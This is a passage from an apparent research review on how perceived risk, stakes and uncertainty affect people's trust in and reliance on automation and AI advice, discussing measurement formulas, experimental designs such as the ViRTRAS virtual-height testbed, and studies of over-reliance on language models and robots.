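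If a pharmacist makes 6 errors in 120 prescriptions with her software and 8 in 80 by hand, the error rates are 5% and 10%, and the relative risk is 5% divided by 10%, or 0.5. A value below 1 means tasks failed less often with the automation, which is a reason to use it, while a value above 1 is a reason for caution. The comparison is fair only if the tasks are similar. If she saves the hardest prescriptions for the software, it will look worse than it is.

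These rates treat every failure alike. Where a task has a scoring system, researchers can count lost points instead and give serious failures larger penalties. In one driving simulator, participants lost 2 points for straying from their lane, 50 for hitting a vehicle and 100 for hitting a pedestrian. The researchers calculated

relative risk = points lost with the automation on / (points lost by hand + 1)

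The added 1 prevents division by zero when a driver has lost no points while driving manually. The penalties account for severity, but the researchers chose their values. Fifty small lane errors lose a driver as many points as running over a pedestrian, and few drivers would agree that they are equally bad.

Unlike the ratio of failure rates, this formula also does not account for how long the automation was on. Suppose a driver loses 18 points in nine minutes with the automation and 5 points in one minute of driving by hand. The automation was safer, since she lost 2 points per minute with it and 5 without it, but the relative risk is 18 / 6 = 3, which makes it look riskier. In the simulator, after about the first four minutes, the average relative risk was higher with reliable automation than with unreliable automation, probably in part because drivers left the reliable automation on for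 longer.

Even a well-designed ratio describes what happened, which may differ from what the person perceived. If the pharmacist's software missed six errors and she noticed none, the software's failure rate in her record is still 5%, although she may believe it is perfect. A colleague with the same record who caught one of the errors just before a child took the medicine may consider the software very dangerous. The simulator displayed the score, so drivers had some information about their losses, but a driver who was watching the road may not have known which points she lost while the automation was on.

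A failure rate does not measure uncertainty either, although Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues introduce their formulas with Sitkin and Pablo's uncertainty-based definition of risk. A system that fails at every task has the highest possible failure rate, but there is no uncertainty about whether it will fail at the next one.

The gap between actual and perceived risk matters when researchers infer trust from such records. In one model, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues estimate trust by multiplying the average relative risk by the share of time the automation was on and by the share of all lost points that were lost while it was on. If two people use automation for the same share of time, the one whose automation performs worse therefore receives the higher trust value. This is reasonable if she knows about the failures and keeps using the automation anyway. If she has not noticed them,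 the higher value reflects her ignorance of the failures rather than greater trust.

Performance records are still useful alongside questionnaires. Researchers can measure how far perceived likelihood departs from actual likelihood by asking pharmacists to estimate how many errors their software makes, then counting the errors. A general rating of riskiness cannot be compared with a failure rate, because no failure rate corresponds to "4 out of 7".

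### Asking about each component

To measure likelihood, severity and uncertainty separately, researchers have to ask about each one and name the event they mean. "How likely is something to go wrong?" could refer to a slow program, a missed error or a patient's death. For the pharmacy software, the questions might be these.

| What the answer measures | Question |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of an error | Out of 100 dangerous prescriptions, how many would the software fail to flag? |
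| Likelihood of harm after an error | If it failed to flag ten, how many of the ten would harm a patient? |
| Severity | If one of them did harm a patient, how bad would the harm be? |
| Uncertainty about the odds | What are the lowest and highest numbers of unflagged prescriptions you would consider realistic? |
| Overall perceived risk | How risky would it be to follow the software without checking? |

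In the question about severity, researchers ask people to assume that the harm has happened, so that they do not give a lower answer because they think it improbable. The question is about harm to the patient, so researchers who want to know what the pharmacist herself could lose need another question about her job, money or reputation.

The range shows how sure people are when their best estimates are the same. Two pharmacists may both expect 5 misses in 100, but one may give a range of 4 to 6 while the other, who is much less sure, gives a range of 0 to 10. Researchers don't need to ask separately how uncertain people are about whether the *next* dangerous prescription will get through, because that uncertainty follows from the estimated likelihood.

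Researchers applying the Sandia model would also ask how many dangerous prescriptions the pharmacist would miss if she worked by hand. They could separate situational from relational risk by repeating the questions for the same software on another ward and for different software on the same ward.

These questions also need validation, and the videos of robots show why the choice of cases matters. Researchers could describe eight programs to participants, covering every combination of a low or high error rate, mild or grave consequences, and a short or long record of testing. One error in 20 test cases and 100 errors in 2,000 are both a rate of 5%, but the longer record leaves much less doubt about that rate. If the questions work, people should give higher estimates of likelihood for higher error rates, higher ratings of severity for graver consequences, and narrower ranges for longer records.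 If they also give higher estimates of likelihood when the consequences are grave, their feelings about the harm may be affecting their judgement of its probability.

It also matters whether researchers ask about risk before or after a decision. If they ask a pharmacist about patient deaths before she decides, she may check more than she normally would. If they ask afterwards, she may call the risk small to appear consistent with having just followed the software. Researchers can estimate both effects by asking one group before the decision and another after it, and by not asking a third group about risk at all.

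## Why experiments seldom vary risk, and how it can be done

Even a good questionnaire cannot show how risk affects reliance if every participant faces the same risk. Researchers have to vary the risk, either between participants or over time for the same participants, and keep everything else the same. By most accounts, few researchers do this.

### How rare it is

The fullest count covers whether participants have anything to lose at all, rather than whether experiments vary the risk. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) examined 83 papers in which people made decisions with the help of an AI system. Twelve studies contained no element of vulnerability. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 attached real consequences to people's decisions, most often money (12 studies) and occasionally a wait of a few seconds after each mistake (3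 studies). Virtual consequences, such as lost game points or a simulated car accident, appeared in 48 studies, some of which also used real consequences.

These figures show how often vulnerability is present, not how often it varies. If every participant can win the same $5 bonus, they all have something to lose, but the researcher cannot tell whether they would have checked more for $50. The review also draws almost entirely on computing conferences, so it covers little of the older research on cockpits, alarms and control rooms.

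Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six experiments and surveys chosen because they involved risk, uncertainty or conflicting information. They list only one, by Fahnenstich, Rieger and Roesler (2024), as manipulating risk. In most of the experiments, the risk was only described, and participants had nothing material to lose. One in six is low for studies chosen partly for their connection with risk, but six studies are too few to estimate a rate for the field, and Fike and colleagues did not aim for complete coverage.

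The claim that experiments seldom vary risk rests on reviewers' judgement, not on a count. Satterfield writes in a dissertation, *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, that risk has not been studied extensively. *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (2022) notes, citing earlier work, that experiments on trust in AI do not explicitly include risk, and Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker came to a similar view of automation research. These writers have read many of the same papers, and Satterfield, whose dissertation is about risk, has some reason to stress the gap. Still, discussions of the subject keep returning to the same few experiments, as one would expect if there were few others.

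The gap matters because Jacovi and colleagues hold that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness. An expert can assess trustworthiness even when nothing is at risk.

### Reasons for keeping risk constant

Ethics is the most obvious reason. Researchers may not endanger a patient to see whether a pharmacist checks more carefully. *Fear of heights shapes postural responses to vibration-induced balance perturbation*, a study of balance, makes the same point about testing people on a small unprotected platform 40 metres above the ground. Ethics explains why experiments with grave risks are missing, but not why so many keep mild risks constant. A researcher who already pays a bonus can double it for half of the participants without hurting anyone.

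A second difficulty is that participants know a simulation is safe. Vereschak and colleagues mention a simulated emergency evacuation that participants rated only 1.5 out of 7 for credibility. But people can still feel at risk when they know they are safe. In *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, participants walked a virtual plank in mid-air and reported feeling at greater risk the further out they went (β = 0.17, *p* = 0.022).

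Feeling at risk does not guarantee realistic behaviour. The balance researchers acknowledge having no evidence that their results would be fully equivalent at a real height. A project description from Penn State warns of *risk compensation*, in which people take more chances because they feel safer. If this happens in a simulator, participants may check too little in every condition, so the amount of checking is a poor guide to real work. Differences between conditions can still be informative. If people check more on a high ramp than on a low one, the height has affected them, although the effect might be larger or smaller where a fall could kill.

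Small payments can give participants a real choice about whether to check an aid, even though the loss at stake is much smaller than an injury. The decision depends on how that loss compares with the effort of checking, which is also small in a laboratory. Suppose participants value their time at $15 an hour and a check takes 10 seconds, which is worth about 4 cents. If the aid errs in 5% of cases and a check catches 80% of its errors, as in the pharmacy illustration, checking is worthwhile once an error costs more than about $1.

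Money cannot reproduce dread, and given Rottenstreich and Hsee's comparison of cash with electric shocks, researchers cannot assume that results from experiments with payments also hold for bodily harm. Larger payments are not a simple remedy. Vereschak and colleagues warn that very high bonuses can put participants under unnecessary pressure, while very small ones may have no effect.

Risk is also hard to change without changing something else. The fog in the Michigan driving experiment, for example, also made the warnings harder to check. Fear can also affect how people make decisions. When people played a gambling game in a threatening virtual environment, their choices became more erratic and they concentrated on short-term gains. A frightened person who skips a check may therefore be thinking less clearly rather than trusting the aid more. Researchers can avoid some of these problems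 by changing the consequences of an error but not the task.

Experiments may seldom vary risk partly because some researchers do not think of trust as involving a possible loss, so they have little reason to create one, let alone vary it. Only 22 of the 83 papers that Vereschak and colleagues examined define trust, and only 3 of the 11 definitions used in those papers mention vulnerability.

### Ways of creating risk

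The methods differ in which component of risk they change, how seriously participants take them and what else they affect.

| Method | Main component | Believability | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | Likelihood or severity | Low, since nobody loses anything | Participants' guesses about how they should behave |
| Longer or repeated session | Severity | Good if people believe the threat | Effort on the whole task |
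| Payment by performance | Severity, and likelihood if chance affects the payment | High, but only for small losses | Effort and pressure to perform |
| Virtual height | Severity | High as a feeling | Fear, balance and walking speed |
| Bad weather in a simulator | Likelihood | Moderate | Visibility, workload and the ability to check |
| Erratic traffic in a simulator | Likelihood | Moderate | Workload and doubts about the automation |
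| Staged emergency | Severity | Uncertain | Time pressure, stress and confusion |
| Accident rates | Likelihood | Depends on whether people accept the figures | Opinion of the system, if the figures concern it |

Cover stories are the cheapest method and the easiest to control. Perkins and colleagues used them to vary the hazards on a road, and Lyons and Stokes (2012) used them to vary the chance of an attack on a military route. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) varied the stakes and six other factors, such as whether the system could explain its decisions, with two levels of each. The combinations made 128 written scenarios, which 362 participants rated. Because each level of stakes appeared with every combination of the other factors, differences in those factors could not explain an effect of stakes. But participants only rated written descriptions of a decision process and did not decide whether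 to accept a recommendation, so the ratings measure attitudes and not reliance.

Threatening participants' time exposes them to a small but real loss. Chancey and colleagues (2017) told one group that poor performance would prolong the session without further pay, and Sato and colleagues (2020) told one group that they might have to repeat the experiment. The comparison groups received no such warning. Because these experiments compare some loss with none, they cannot show whether doubling the loss would double the effect. The threat also depends on overall performance, so participants cannot easily tell how much leaving one recommendation unchecked adds to their risk, and they may respond by working harder at everything.

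Researchers can use payments to attach an exact loss to each mistake. Of the 12 studies that used money in the review by Vereschak and colleagues, 8 only paid bonuses and 4 also deducted money for mistakes. Because of loss aversion, participants may mind a deduction more than a missed bonus of the same size. But the deducted money usually comes from a sum the researchers have just provided, and people may be more careless with it than with their own.

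Driving simulators show drivers the danger, so they do not have to imagine it from a story. However, researchers have less control over what else changes when they vary the risk. A car that swerves in front of the driver makes a collision more likely, but it also gives her more to watch and may make her wonder whether the automation can cope, as in the scenarios of *No Risk No Trust*. Researchers can reduce this problem by letting the driver see equally far in every condition and by showing her beforehand that the automation handles each kind of traffic equally well.

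A staged emergency could be the most convincing method, because participants may not realise that it is part of the experiment. But this requires deception, since participants who are told that the emergency is staged know that the researchers will not let anyone get hurt. Emergencies also put people in a hurry, so someone who follows a robot towards an exit may trust it, or may have no time to look for another way out. Vereschak and colleagues advise that researchers who use virtual consequences should measure how engaged participants are and how realistically they are likely to behave.

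Researchers can vary perceived risk without changing the task by telling participants different accident rates. They could tell one group that a road has 2 accidents a year and another that it has 20. If the figures describe the road, they should change situational risk, but if they describe accidents caused by the car's automation, they change relational risk and give people a direct reason to trust the automation less. The method suits short experiments best, because participants who drive for an hour without incident may stop believing the higher figure. It also requires either two roads with different accident records or a false statement that researchers correct afterwards.

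### ViRTRAS

*Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* (Hoesterey and Onnasch, 2021) introduced ViRTRAS, the Virtual Reality Testbed for Risk and Automation Studies, which was designed to make participants feel physically threatened without any danger of real injury. The experiment with the ramps at half a metre and 70 metres used this testbed.

The participant wears a headset and walks around the laboratory. In the story, she works at a prototype transmitter on another planet, where "information clouds" travel through tall masts and sometimes freeze. When one freezes, a capsule carries her to the cloud. She then has to extend a ramp, walk across it and reset the cloud by hand.

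First she must find out whether the atmosphere will damage the ramp. Six of the seven possible atmospheric conditions are harmful and require different protective alloys. She can identify the condition from four readings: electricity, temperature, cosmic radiation and pH. Two particular readings are enough to confirm a harmful condition, but she needs all four to be sure that the atmosphere is harmless. If it is harmful, she mixes the right alloy from four liquids. Every 10 to 20 seconds a voice also calls out an operator number, and she has to press a trigger when it is her own, as it is in a quarter of the calls.

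If she steps onto the ramp without the alloy it needs, the ramp starts to crack, with visible and audible warnings. She can still hurry back to the capsule, but if she is too slow, the ramp breaks and she falls for 1.5 seconds before the scene fades to white, so she never experiences hitting the ground.

An automated aid helps with the diagnosis. A simple version reports whether something is wrong and whether the cause is chemical or energetic, which leaves three possible conditions. An advanced version names the condition and shows which liquids to mix, so the participant could cross without taking any readings. The researchers measure verification by the share of necessary readings she takes. If she needs two and takes one, her score is 50%. They also time her decision until she starts mixing or extends the ramp. They exclude the walk because people may walk more slowly at 70 metres even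 if they have checked no more carefully.

The main advantage of ViRTRAS is that the instruments, the readings and the consequences for the ramp are the same at both heights. Height makes a fall worse without making the aid less reliable or harder to check. It does not isolate the severity of a fall perfectly, because a frightened participant may also think a fall more likely and find it harder to concentrate.

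In the validation study, participants perceived more risk at the greater height, with medium to large effects on both subjective and objective measures. In a dissertation based on the testbed, Hösterey also concludes that the manipulation worked. These findings are good evidence that height changes how risky the task feels, but they do not establish that someone on a virtual ramp weighs an aid's advice as a pilot or a surgeon would.

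The ethical safeguards limit what researchers can learn from the testbed. In the later experiment, the invitation warned people about heights and virtual falls, a questionnaire screened out those with a pathological fear of heights, and participants could take off the headset or stop at any time without penalty. Of the 82 people who came, the researchers excluded one because of the questionnaire, and another stopped after first seeing the drop. The results therefore leave out some of the people who would have felt the most risk. The researchers also did not want perceived risk to reach extreme levels, because that might have been unethical.

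Time is another constraint. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response*, a study of fear on a virtual plank, kept the exposure to about three minutes on average, and nobody complained of sickness. The 32 trials of the ViRTRAS experiment took about 22 minutes with the advanced aid and 29 with the simple one, not counting training and breaks. Perceived risk fell even within this time. Much longer sessions could exhaust people, so to study how they behave once they are thoroughly used to a danger, researchers would have to invite the same participants back several times.

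In that experiment the aid was also always right, so anyone who followed the advanced aid's advice correctly was safe at either height. An aid that sometimes failed would give participants a better reason to check its advice, and would let researchers vary how likely a fall is as well as how bad it would be.

### Varying likelihood and severity separately

Each of the methods described so far can change more than one component of risk at once. With payments, researchers can vary likelihood and severity independently in a *two-by-two design*, which combines two levels of each. Suppose participants decide whether to approve invented prescriptions, and an aid judges whether each dose is safe. Participants can accept its judgment or pay 5 cents for a check that always reveals the right answer. Every condition has 40 prescriptions, and the aid is wrong about 4 of them.

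If a participant accepts a wrong verdict, a random draw determines whether she loses money, just as a nurse may or may not notice a real error in time. The chance of a loss is 20% or 80%, and the loss is $1 or $4. The table shows the expected loss from accepting one verdict without checking it.

| | Loss of $1 | Loss of $4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of a loss after an error | 2 cents | 8 cents |
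| 80% chance of a loss after an error | 8 cents | 32 cents |

A person who minimised her expected loss would accept every verdict in the condition where that loss is 2 cents and check every verdict in the other three. The two conditions with an expected loss of 8 cents are the most informative. Under the product rule, people should check equally often in both. But with the decision weights and values that Kahneman and Tversky estimated, the rarer loss of $4 counts about 1.4 times as much as the more frequent loss of $1, so people should check more often when they could lose $4.

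Each participant completes all four conditions in a varied order, and at the end the researchers pay her for one condition chosen at random. She starts each condition with $18. The most she can lose is $17.80, by accepting all four wrong verdicts ($16) and checking the other 36 ($1.80), so she can never owe money. Some participants will realise what the researchers are varying and adjust their behaviour. Comparing only the first condition each person completes would show whether this affects the results.

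Using separate groups for the whole experiment would avoid the problem but require many more people. Researchers would need about 32 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of severity of half a standard deviation. Testing whether severity matters more when a loss is likely would take four times as many people for an effect of the same size, or about 500 in total. The median study in the review by Vereschak and colleagues had 48 participants, so the need for large samples may be another reason why researchers seldom vary risk.

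The design also needs questions that test whether the manipulation worked as intended. After each condition, participants estimate how many of ten accepted errors would cost them money and rate how bad one such loss would be. The first answer should depend only on the chance of a loss, and the second only on its size. Participants also estimate how many of 100 verdicts are wrong and rate how demanding the task is. Neither answer should differ between conditions. If people think the aid makes more mistakes when they could lose $4, the manipulation has also changed relational risk, and a difference in checking could have more than one cause. Participants should also rate their trust separately, to show whether it changed along with their behaviour.

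Feedback could also undermine the design, because participants who check more discover more of the aid's errors, and those who often lose money may blame the aid. The researchers should therefore tell everyone after each prescription whether the aid was right, and reveal losses only at the end of the session. They should also say that the aid is wrong in about 10% of cases, without giving the exact number of errors. If participants knew there were four, anyone who had already seen four would know that the remaining verdicts were correct.

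Stating the odds prevents differences in ambiguity, but uncertainty about whether a loss will occur still varies. The chance of losing money on an unchecked verdict is 2% or 8%, and at 8% people can be less sure that they will lose nothing. A further condition could replace the 20% chance with an unknown chance between 0 and 40%, so that people would know the odds less precisely but the average would stay the same.

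The same design would work in ViRTRAS with an aid that sometimes errs. Height would determine severity, and researchers could vary likelihood by making a ramp with the wrong alloy break in 20% or 80% of cases. This would show whether likelihood matters less when people fear a fall than when they fear losing a few dollars. It would not test the product rule as precisely, however, because a virtual fall has no dollar value.

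## Higher stakes and reliance on decision aids and AI advice

In some experiments, people relied less on a system when the stakes were higher, while in others they relied on it as much or more. Both results are possible if people compare expected losses. Higher stakes give them more reason to check the system's output if they can, and otherwise to rely on whichever they expect to make fewer errors, the system or themselves. To judge whether a result fits this explanation, readers need to know what participants could do besides follow the system and how accurate they believed it was.

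### Advice from language models

The largest recent experiments concern language models, the systems behind chatbots. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer. Some had access to a language model's answers, and the researchers had chosen questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

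Three of the experiments varied the stakes. About half of the participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The others' answers did not affect their pay. The table shows how participants with access to the model behaved with and without money at stake.

| Experiment | Advice requested (out of 6) | Right answers | Declined to answer |
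|---|---|---|---|
| 812 participants | 5.4 → 4.9 | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| 843 participants, with a reminder of the payment at each question | 5.3 → 4.5 | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
| 853 participants, with the advice always on the screen | not applicable | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

Having money at stake made people rely on the model somewhat less. They requested its advice less often, but this is weak evidence because a person can ask for advice and then ignore it. The third experiment is more convincing because everyone with access saw the advice, and the share of wrong answers still fell from about 92% to 79%.

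Some people with money at stake more likely preferred their own memory to the model's answer than looked up the answers elsewhere, although Marcoccia and colleagues did not record lookups. If money had led participants to look up answers, it should also have improved the accuracy of people without access to the model. Their accuracy rose with money from 28% to 33% in the first experiment, but stayed at about 27% in the other two.

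Having the model's advice affected how often people declined to answer far more than having money at stake did. With money at stake, people without the model declined to answer 21% to 41% of the questions, compared with 2% to 8% for people with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often and that access to the model would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments showed this weakening.

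Participants gained as much for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. When money was at stake, participants with the model lost an average of about 6 cents per question, while those without it lost about 1 cent.

These losses are still compatible with the expected-loss account if participants misjudged how often the model was wrong. In the first experiment, which also measured confidence, participants with access to the model and money at stake had an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If that rating is read as a probability, they expected to *gain* nearly 5 cents per question. Their confidence was understandable, since people mostly ask chatbots easier questions. Several newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same film questions correctly, although all of them failed on the hardest one.

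Two other results fit less well. Without the model, people with money at stake rated their confidence at only 38 on average, yet they answered 79% of the questions. Perhaps they enjoyed guessing more than they minded losing ten cents. The drop in requests is also puzzling, because asking the model was free and took only a few seconds, so someone who thought it was usually right had more reason to ask when answers earned money. Money may have made some people think harder about whether the model could know such details, but their confidence was only slightly lower with money (73.5) than without it (75.9).

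Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also found that money did not stop people from following a faulty AI. They varied whether the AI's answers were right without telling participants. Their three experiments had more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work. In one experiment, participants received feedback and money for each correct answer. An accurate AI increased the benefit of these incentives, while a faulty one lowered accuracy with or without them. Because the payment and feedback were given together, the experiment cannot show the effect of either alone.

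### More checking at a greater height

Participants in the film task had no way to check the model's answer. In the virtual-reality experiment with the ramps, participants could check the aid by taking atmospheric readings, and the researchers wanted to know whether they would take more at 70 metres than at half a metre. Of the 65 participants, 31 had the simple aid and 34 had the advanced one, which gave a full diagnosis. Everyone completed four blocks of four trials at each height, alternating between the two heights. The aid never erred, but the researchers did not tell participants this. They described it as very reliable and told participants always to verify its diagnosis.

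Participants took more of the necessary readings on the high ramp (partial eta squared = 0.10). Almost all of this difference came from the group with the full diagnosis. The other group needed the readings to find the right alloy, so it checked about as much at both heights. An experiment can therefore miss an effect of risk when the task leaves people no choice about how much to check.

People with the full diagnosis checked less than the other group at both heights, but the gap was smaller on the high ramp (0.69 standard deviations) than on the low one (0.94). The researchers had expected it to disappear on the high ramp. Fear of a fall made people more careful, but many still accepted some diagnoses without taking every reading they needed.

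Participants gave the aid similar trust ratings at both heights, although they found the high ramp much riskier. This fits the expected-loss account, which treats severity and reliability as separate. At the start, people with the full diagnosis trusted their aid less than the other group did, yet they relied on it more, checking less over the whole experiment. By the end, both groups trusted their aids about equally.

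People with the full diagnosis took fewer readings as the experiment went on, but the decline was much smaller on the high ramp. The pharmacy illustration shows how experience and stakes could combine to produce this pattern. A pharmacist who lowers her estimate of the software's error rate from 5% to 3.4% after a run of correct results should check only when the loss from an error would exceed about 74 minutes, instead of 50. She would stop checking prescriptions for which the loss is 60 minutes but still check those for which it is 1,000. A decline in fear explains the pattern less well, because perceived risk fell mostly on the high ramp, where checking declined less.

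The researchers excluded three participants who had never checked anything. These participants could not have checked less on the low ramp, so excluding them probably makes the average effect of height look slightly larger. People also took longer to decide on the high ramp, but the evidence that this came mainly from the group with the full diagnosis just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). Greater caution did not produce more correct diagnoses, which is unsurprising because the aid was always right.

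### Hazards, costly errors and injuries

Two older experiments also found that people relied less on automation when mistakes could have worse consequences. Perkins and colleagues told some participants about more road hazards, and those participants used the automated route planner less. In *Age-Related Differences in Reliance Behavior Attributable to Costs Within a Human-Decision Aid System*, Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) varied the penalty for errors in a simple task with an imperfect aid, and people relied on the aid less when the penalty was larger.

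The second result is easier to interpret, because a higher penalty gives participants no reason to doubt the aid. But the road hazards may have made them wonder whether the planner took such dangers into account. If so, they would have relied on the planner less partly because they doubted it, even if nobody thought a bad route would do more harm.

*Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents* (Liehner, Brauner and colleagues, RWTH Aachen University, 2021) describes an experiment that varied what a failure could harm. In a computer game, 43 participants with an average age of 25 decided how to deliver packages. For each delivery, they chose between a machine, such as a driverless forklift, and manual delivery, which never failed. The machine's past record suggested that it succeeded in 60%, 80% or 100% of cases. Each participant made 108 decisions, which covered every combination of reliability,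 risk, setting and source of advice.

| What a failed delivery could harm | Share of deliveries left to the machine |
|---|---|
| Only the machine | 64% |
| Other people's property | 73% |
| People | 36% |
| People and property | 42% |

The researchers kept the expected profits of the two options close together. For example, when a successful machine delivery earned $4,000 and the machine succeeded 80% of the time, its expected profit was $3,200, and manual delivery paid either 10% less ($2,880) or 10% more ($3,520). A participant interested only in expected profit would have used the machine for about half of the deliveries at every level of reliability. Participants actually used it for 27% of deliveries at 60% reliability, 45% at 80% and 89% at 100%.

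Liehner and colleagues suggest that people may underuse even a seemingly perfect machine, since participants used it 89% of the time rather than always. But manual delivery paid more in about half of those trials, so participants could have chosen it for the higher profit.

The possibility of injury mattered mainly when the machine could fail. When the machine had a perfect record, participants still left it 83% of the deliveries that might injure people. Since the overall figure was 36%, they must have left it only about 13% at the two lower levels of reliability. The product rule predicts this pattern, because a loss with zero probability adds nothing to the expected loss, however severe it would be.

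In interviews afterwards, participants said that no sum of money could justify an injury, but people with a less absolute view could have made the same choices. In the example with 80% reliability, leaving the delivery to the machine gains at most $320 on average. If every failure injured someone, manual delivery would be the better choice for anyone who valued avoiding an injury at more than $1,600. A test of whether people will trade money against injury would need a machine that almost never fails and earns far more than manual delivery.

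The result for property is harder to reconcile with expected loss. Participants used the machine more when it could damage other people's property than when it could damage only itself. Some said that property damage was negligible and that they took greater chances in those trials. That would explain equal use of the machine but not greater use. The profits existed only in the game and participants were not paid, so they had no financial reason to be careful with property.

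The setting also had a small effect. Participants left 56% of deliveries to the machine in a warehouse, 54% in a city and 52% in a hospital, although the rules of the game were the same in all three. Some described the hospital as a fragile place where small mistakes could have dramatic consequences. They apparently judged the severity of a failure partly by what they knew about real hospitals.

### Equal or greater reliance

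In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) found that higher stakes made people less critical of an AI system, the opposite of what Johnson had expected. The 52 participants looked at invented X-rays of block-shaped creatures and decided whether each had a bone disease. They judged 40 images alone, then the same images in a different order with advice from an image classifier, which was right about 28 and wrong about 12.

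In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, and participants expected a bonus of £1.50 that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, a warning appeared on the screen, and participants expected a bonus of £4.50 that they could lose if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

With higher stakes, people took longer over each image but more often gave a wrong diagnosis when the classifier was wrong. When a participant had judged an image correctly alone and the classifier then disagreed, the median participant kept the correct answer in 42% of cases with low stakes and 33% with higher stakes. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). Trust was the same in both groups.

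The payment rules make the greater reliance harder to justify. Someone who followed the classifier every time would have been right about 70% of the images, earning about £1 under the low-stakes rules and nothing under the higher-stakes rules. Participants in the higher-stakes group had to find some of the classifier's mistakes to earn any bonus, so following it more closely was a poor strategy if they thought they could find them. It would make more sense if they doubted their own judgement even more than the classifier's. Johnson suggests that the difficulty of the images may have made participants unsure of themselves, and that deferring to the AI may have let them share the responsibility.

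Johnson also reports that, with higher stakes, people increasingly deferred to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but the estimates seem to show only that additional time stopped helping. With low stakes, each additional standard deviation of decision time roughly tripled the odds that a participant kept a correct answer (a factor of 3.09). Higher stakes multiplied this factor by 0.32, which gives 0.99, or almost no effect.

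The experiment provides no clear evidence that participants in the high-stakes group perceived the stakes as higher. Participants' median rating of the task's importance was 5 out of 5 in both groups, which left no room for a difference. The groups also differed in the size of the bonus, the accuracy they needed and the description of the disease. The groups had only 24 and 28 people, so the increase in reliance needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as typical of high-stakes decisions.

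Lyons and Stokes also found that people relied more on a machine when the risk was higher. Their 40 participants chose routes for a military convoy with help from an automated tool and a human adviser, and relied more on the tool when the danger of an attack was high. But the adviser gave no reasons for his recommendations, and in the high-risk trials his route always contradicted the record of previous attacks. Participants could see from the tool why his route looked dangerous, so choosing the tool's route was a sensible way to reduce the expected loss, whatever they thought about machines in general.

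*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) used a similar task with 126 students. A map showed past bomb sites and insurgent areas, and an intelligence officer recommended a different route in a 30-second video. Each student made one choice, then rated their trust in both sources, their workload and how risky the situation had seemed. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more (β = 0.23, *p* = 0.004), but their trust in the map did not differ.

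Pearson and colleagues contrast this with the result of Lyons and Stokes, but the two experiments measured different things. Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and observed reliance, whereas Pearson and colleagues gave everyone the same scenario and analysed trust, without reporting how trust related to the chosen route. The correlation could also arise because trust affected perceived risk. The officer's advice implied that the map's route was unsafe, so a student who believed him had reason to find the situation riskier.

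Satterfield compared trust in an autonomous teammate under low and high risk. A second study examined whether experience with the automation changed the effect of risk. The findings on whether trust falls as risk rises were mixed, but there was clearer evidence that trust fell after people saw the automation fail in training.

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to study reliance on a robot in apparent danger. The robot guided each of 26 participants to a room. Later, an alarm sounded, artificial smoke filled the corridor, and the robot pointed towards an exit the participants had not used. All 26 followed its direction instead of leaving the way they had come in, even though it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier.

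The experiment shows that people may follow a robot in an emergency despite its recent failure, but not that danger made them follow it more. Showing that would require a comparable group choosing between the same exits without smoke or an alarm. Expected loss could explain the behaviour if participants assumed that an emergency robot knew where the fire was and could not quickly check. If they thought the robot was as unreliable as before, expected loss could not explain why they followed it, because they already knew a way out.

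### Grave decisions and uncertain forecasts

Three earlier studies, published between 2019 and 2023, compared trust in algorithms with trust in human judgement. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) focused mainly on whether a task seems objective, and found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem to call for intuition or taste. People also tended to trust algorithms less for tasks they considered more consequential. However, tasks with different stakes can also differ in other ways. Diagnosing a disease, for example, differs from recommending a film in much more than the harm a mistake would do.

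In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz et al., 2023), participants chose between an algorithm that succeeded in 70% of cases and a human expert who succeeded in 60%. These rates were the same for every task. Some participants imagined grave tasks, such as assessing medical scans, while others imagined trivial ones, such as choosing recipes. Participants with grave tasks were more likely to reject the algorithm.

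This contradicts the expected-loss account. The algorithm fails in 30% of cases and the expert in 40%, so choosing the expert adds 0.10 × *L* to the expected loss, where *L* is the loss from a failure. People therefore lose more by rejecting the algorithm when the decision is more serious. Filiz and colleagues call this a tragedy because algorithm aversion is most common where it does the most harm.

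Participants may have chosen the expert because they doubted that the stated success rates would hold for a real patient, or because they expected more blame for leaving a grave decision to a machine. But the serious consequences were imaginary, and the payment for success was the same in every scenario, so participants may have chosen the expert to express a moral view with little to lose. In the film experiments, people saw specific answers from a language model and could lose real money, and most still deferred to it. People may object to algorithms in medicine on principle but still accept a plausible answer when they see one.

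Uncertainty can also reduce reliance on algorithms, even when the stakes stay the same. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, in which people were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was hard to predict. Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that the first small departure from a perfect forecast bothers people most.

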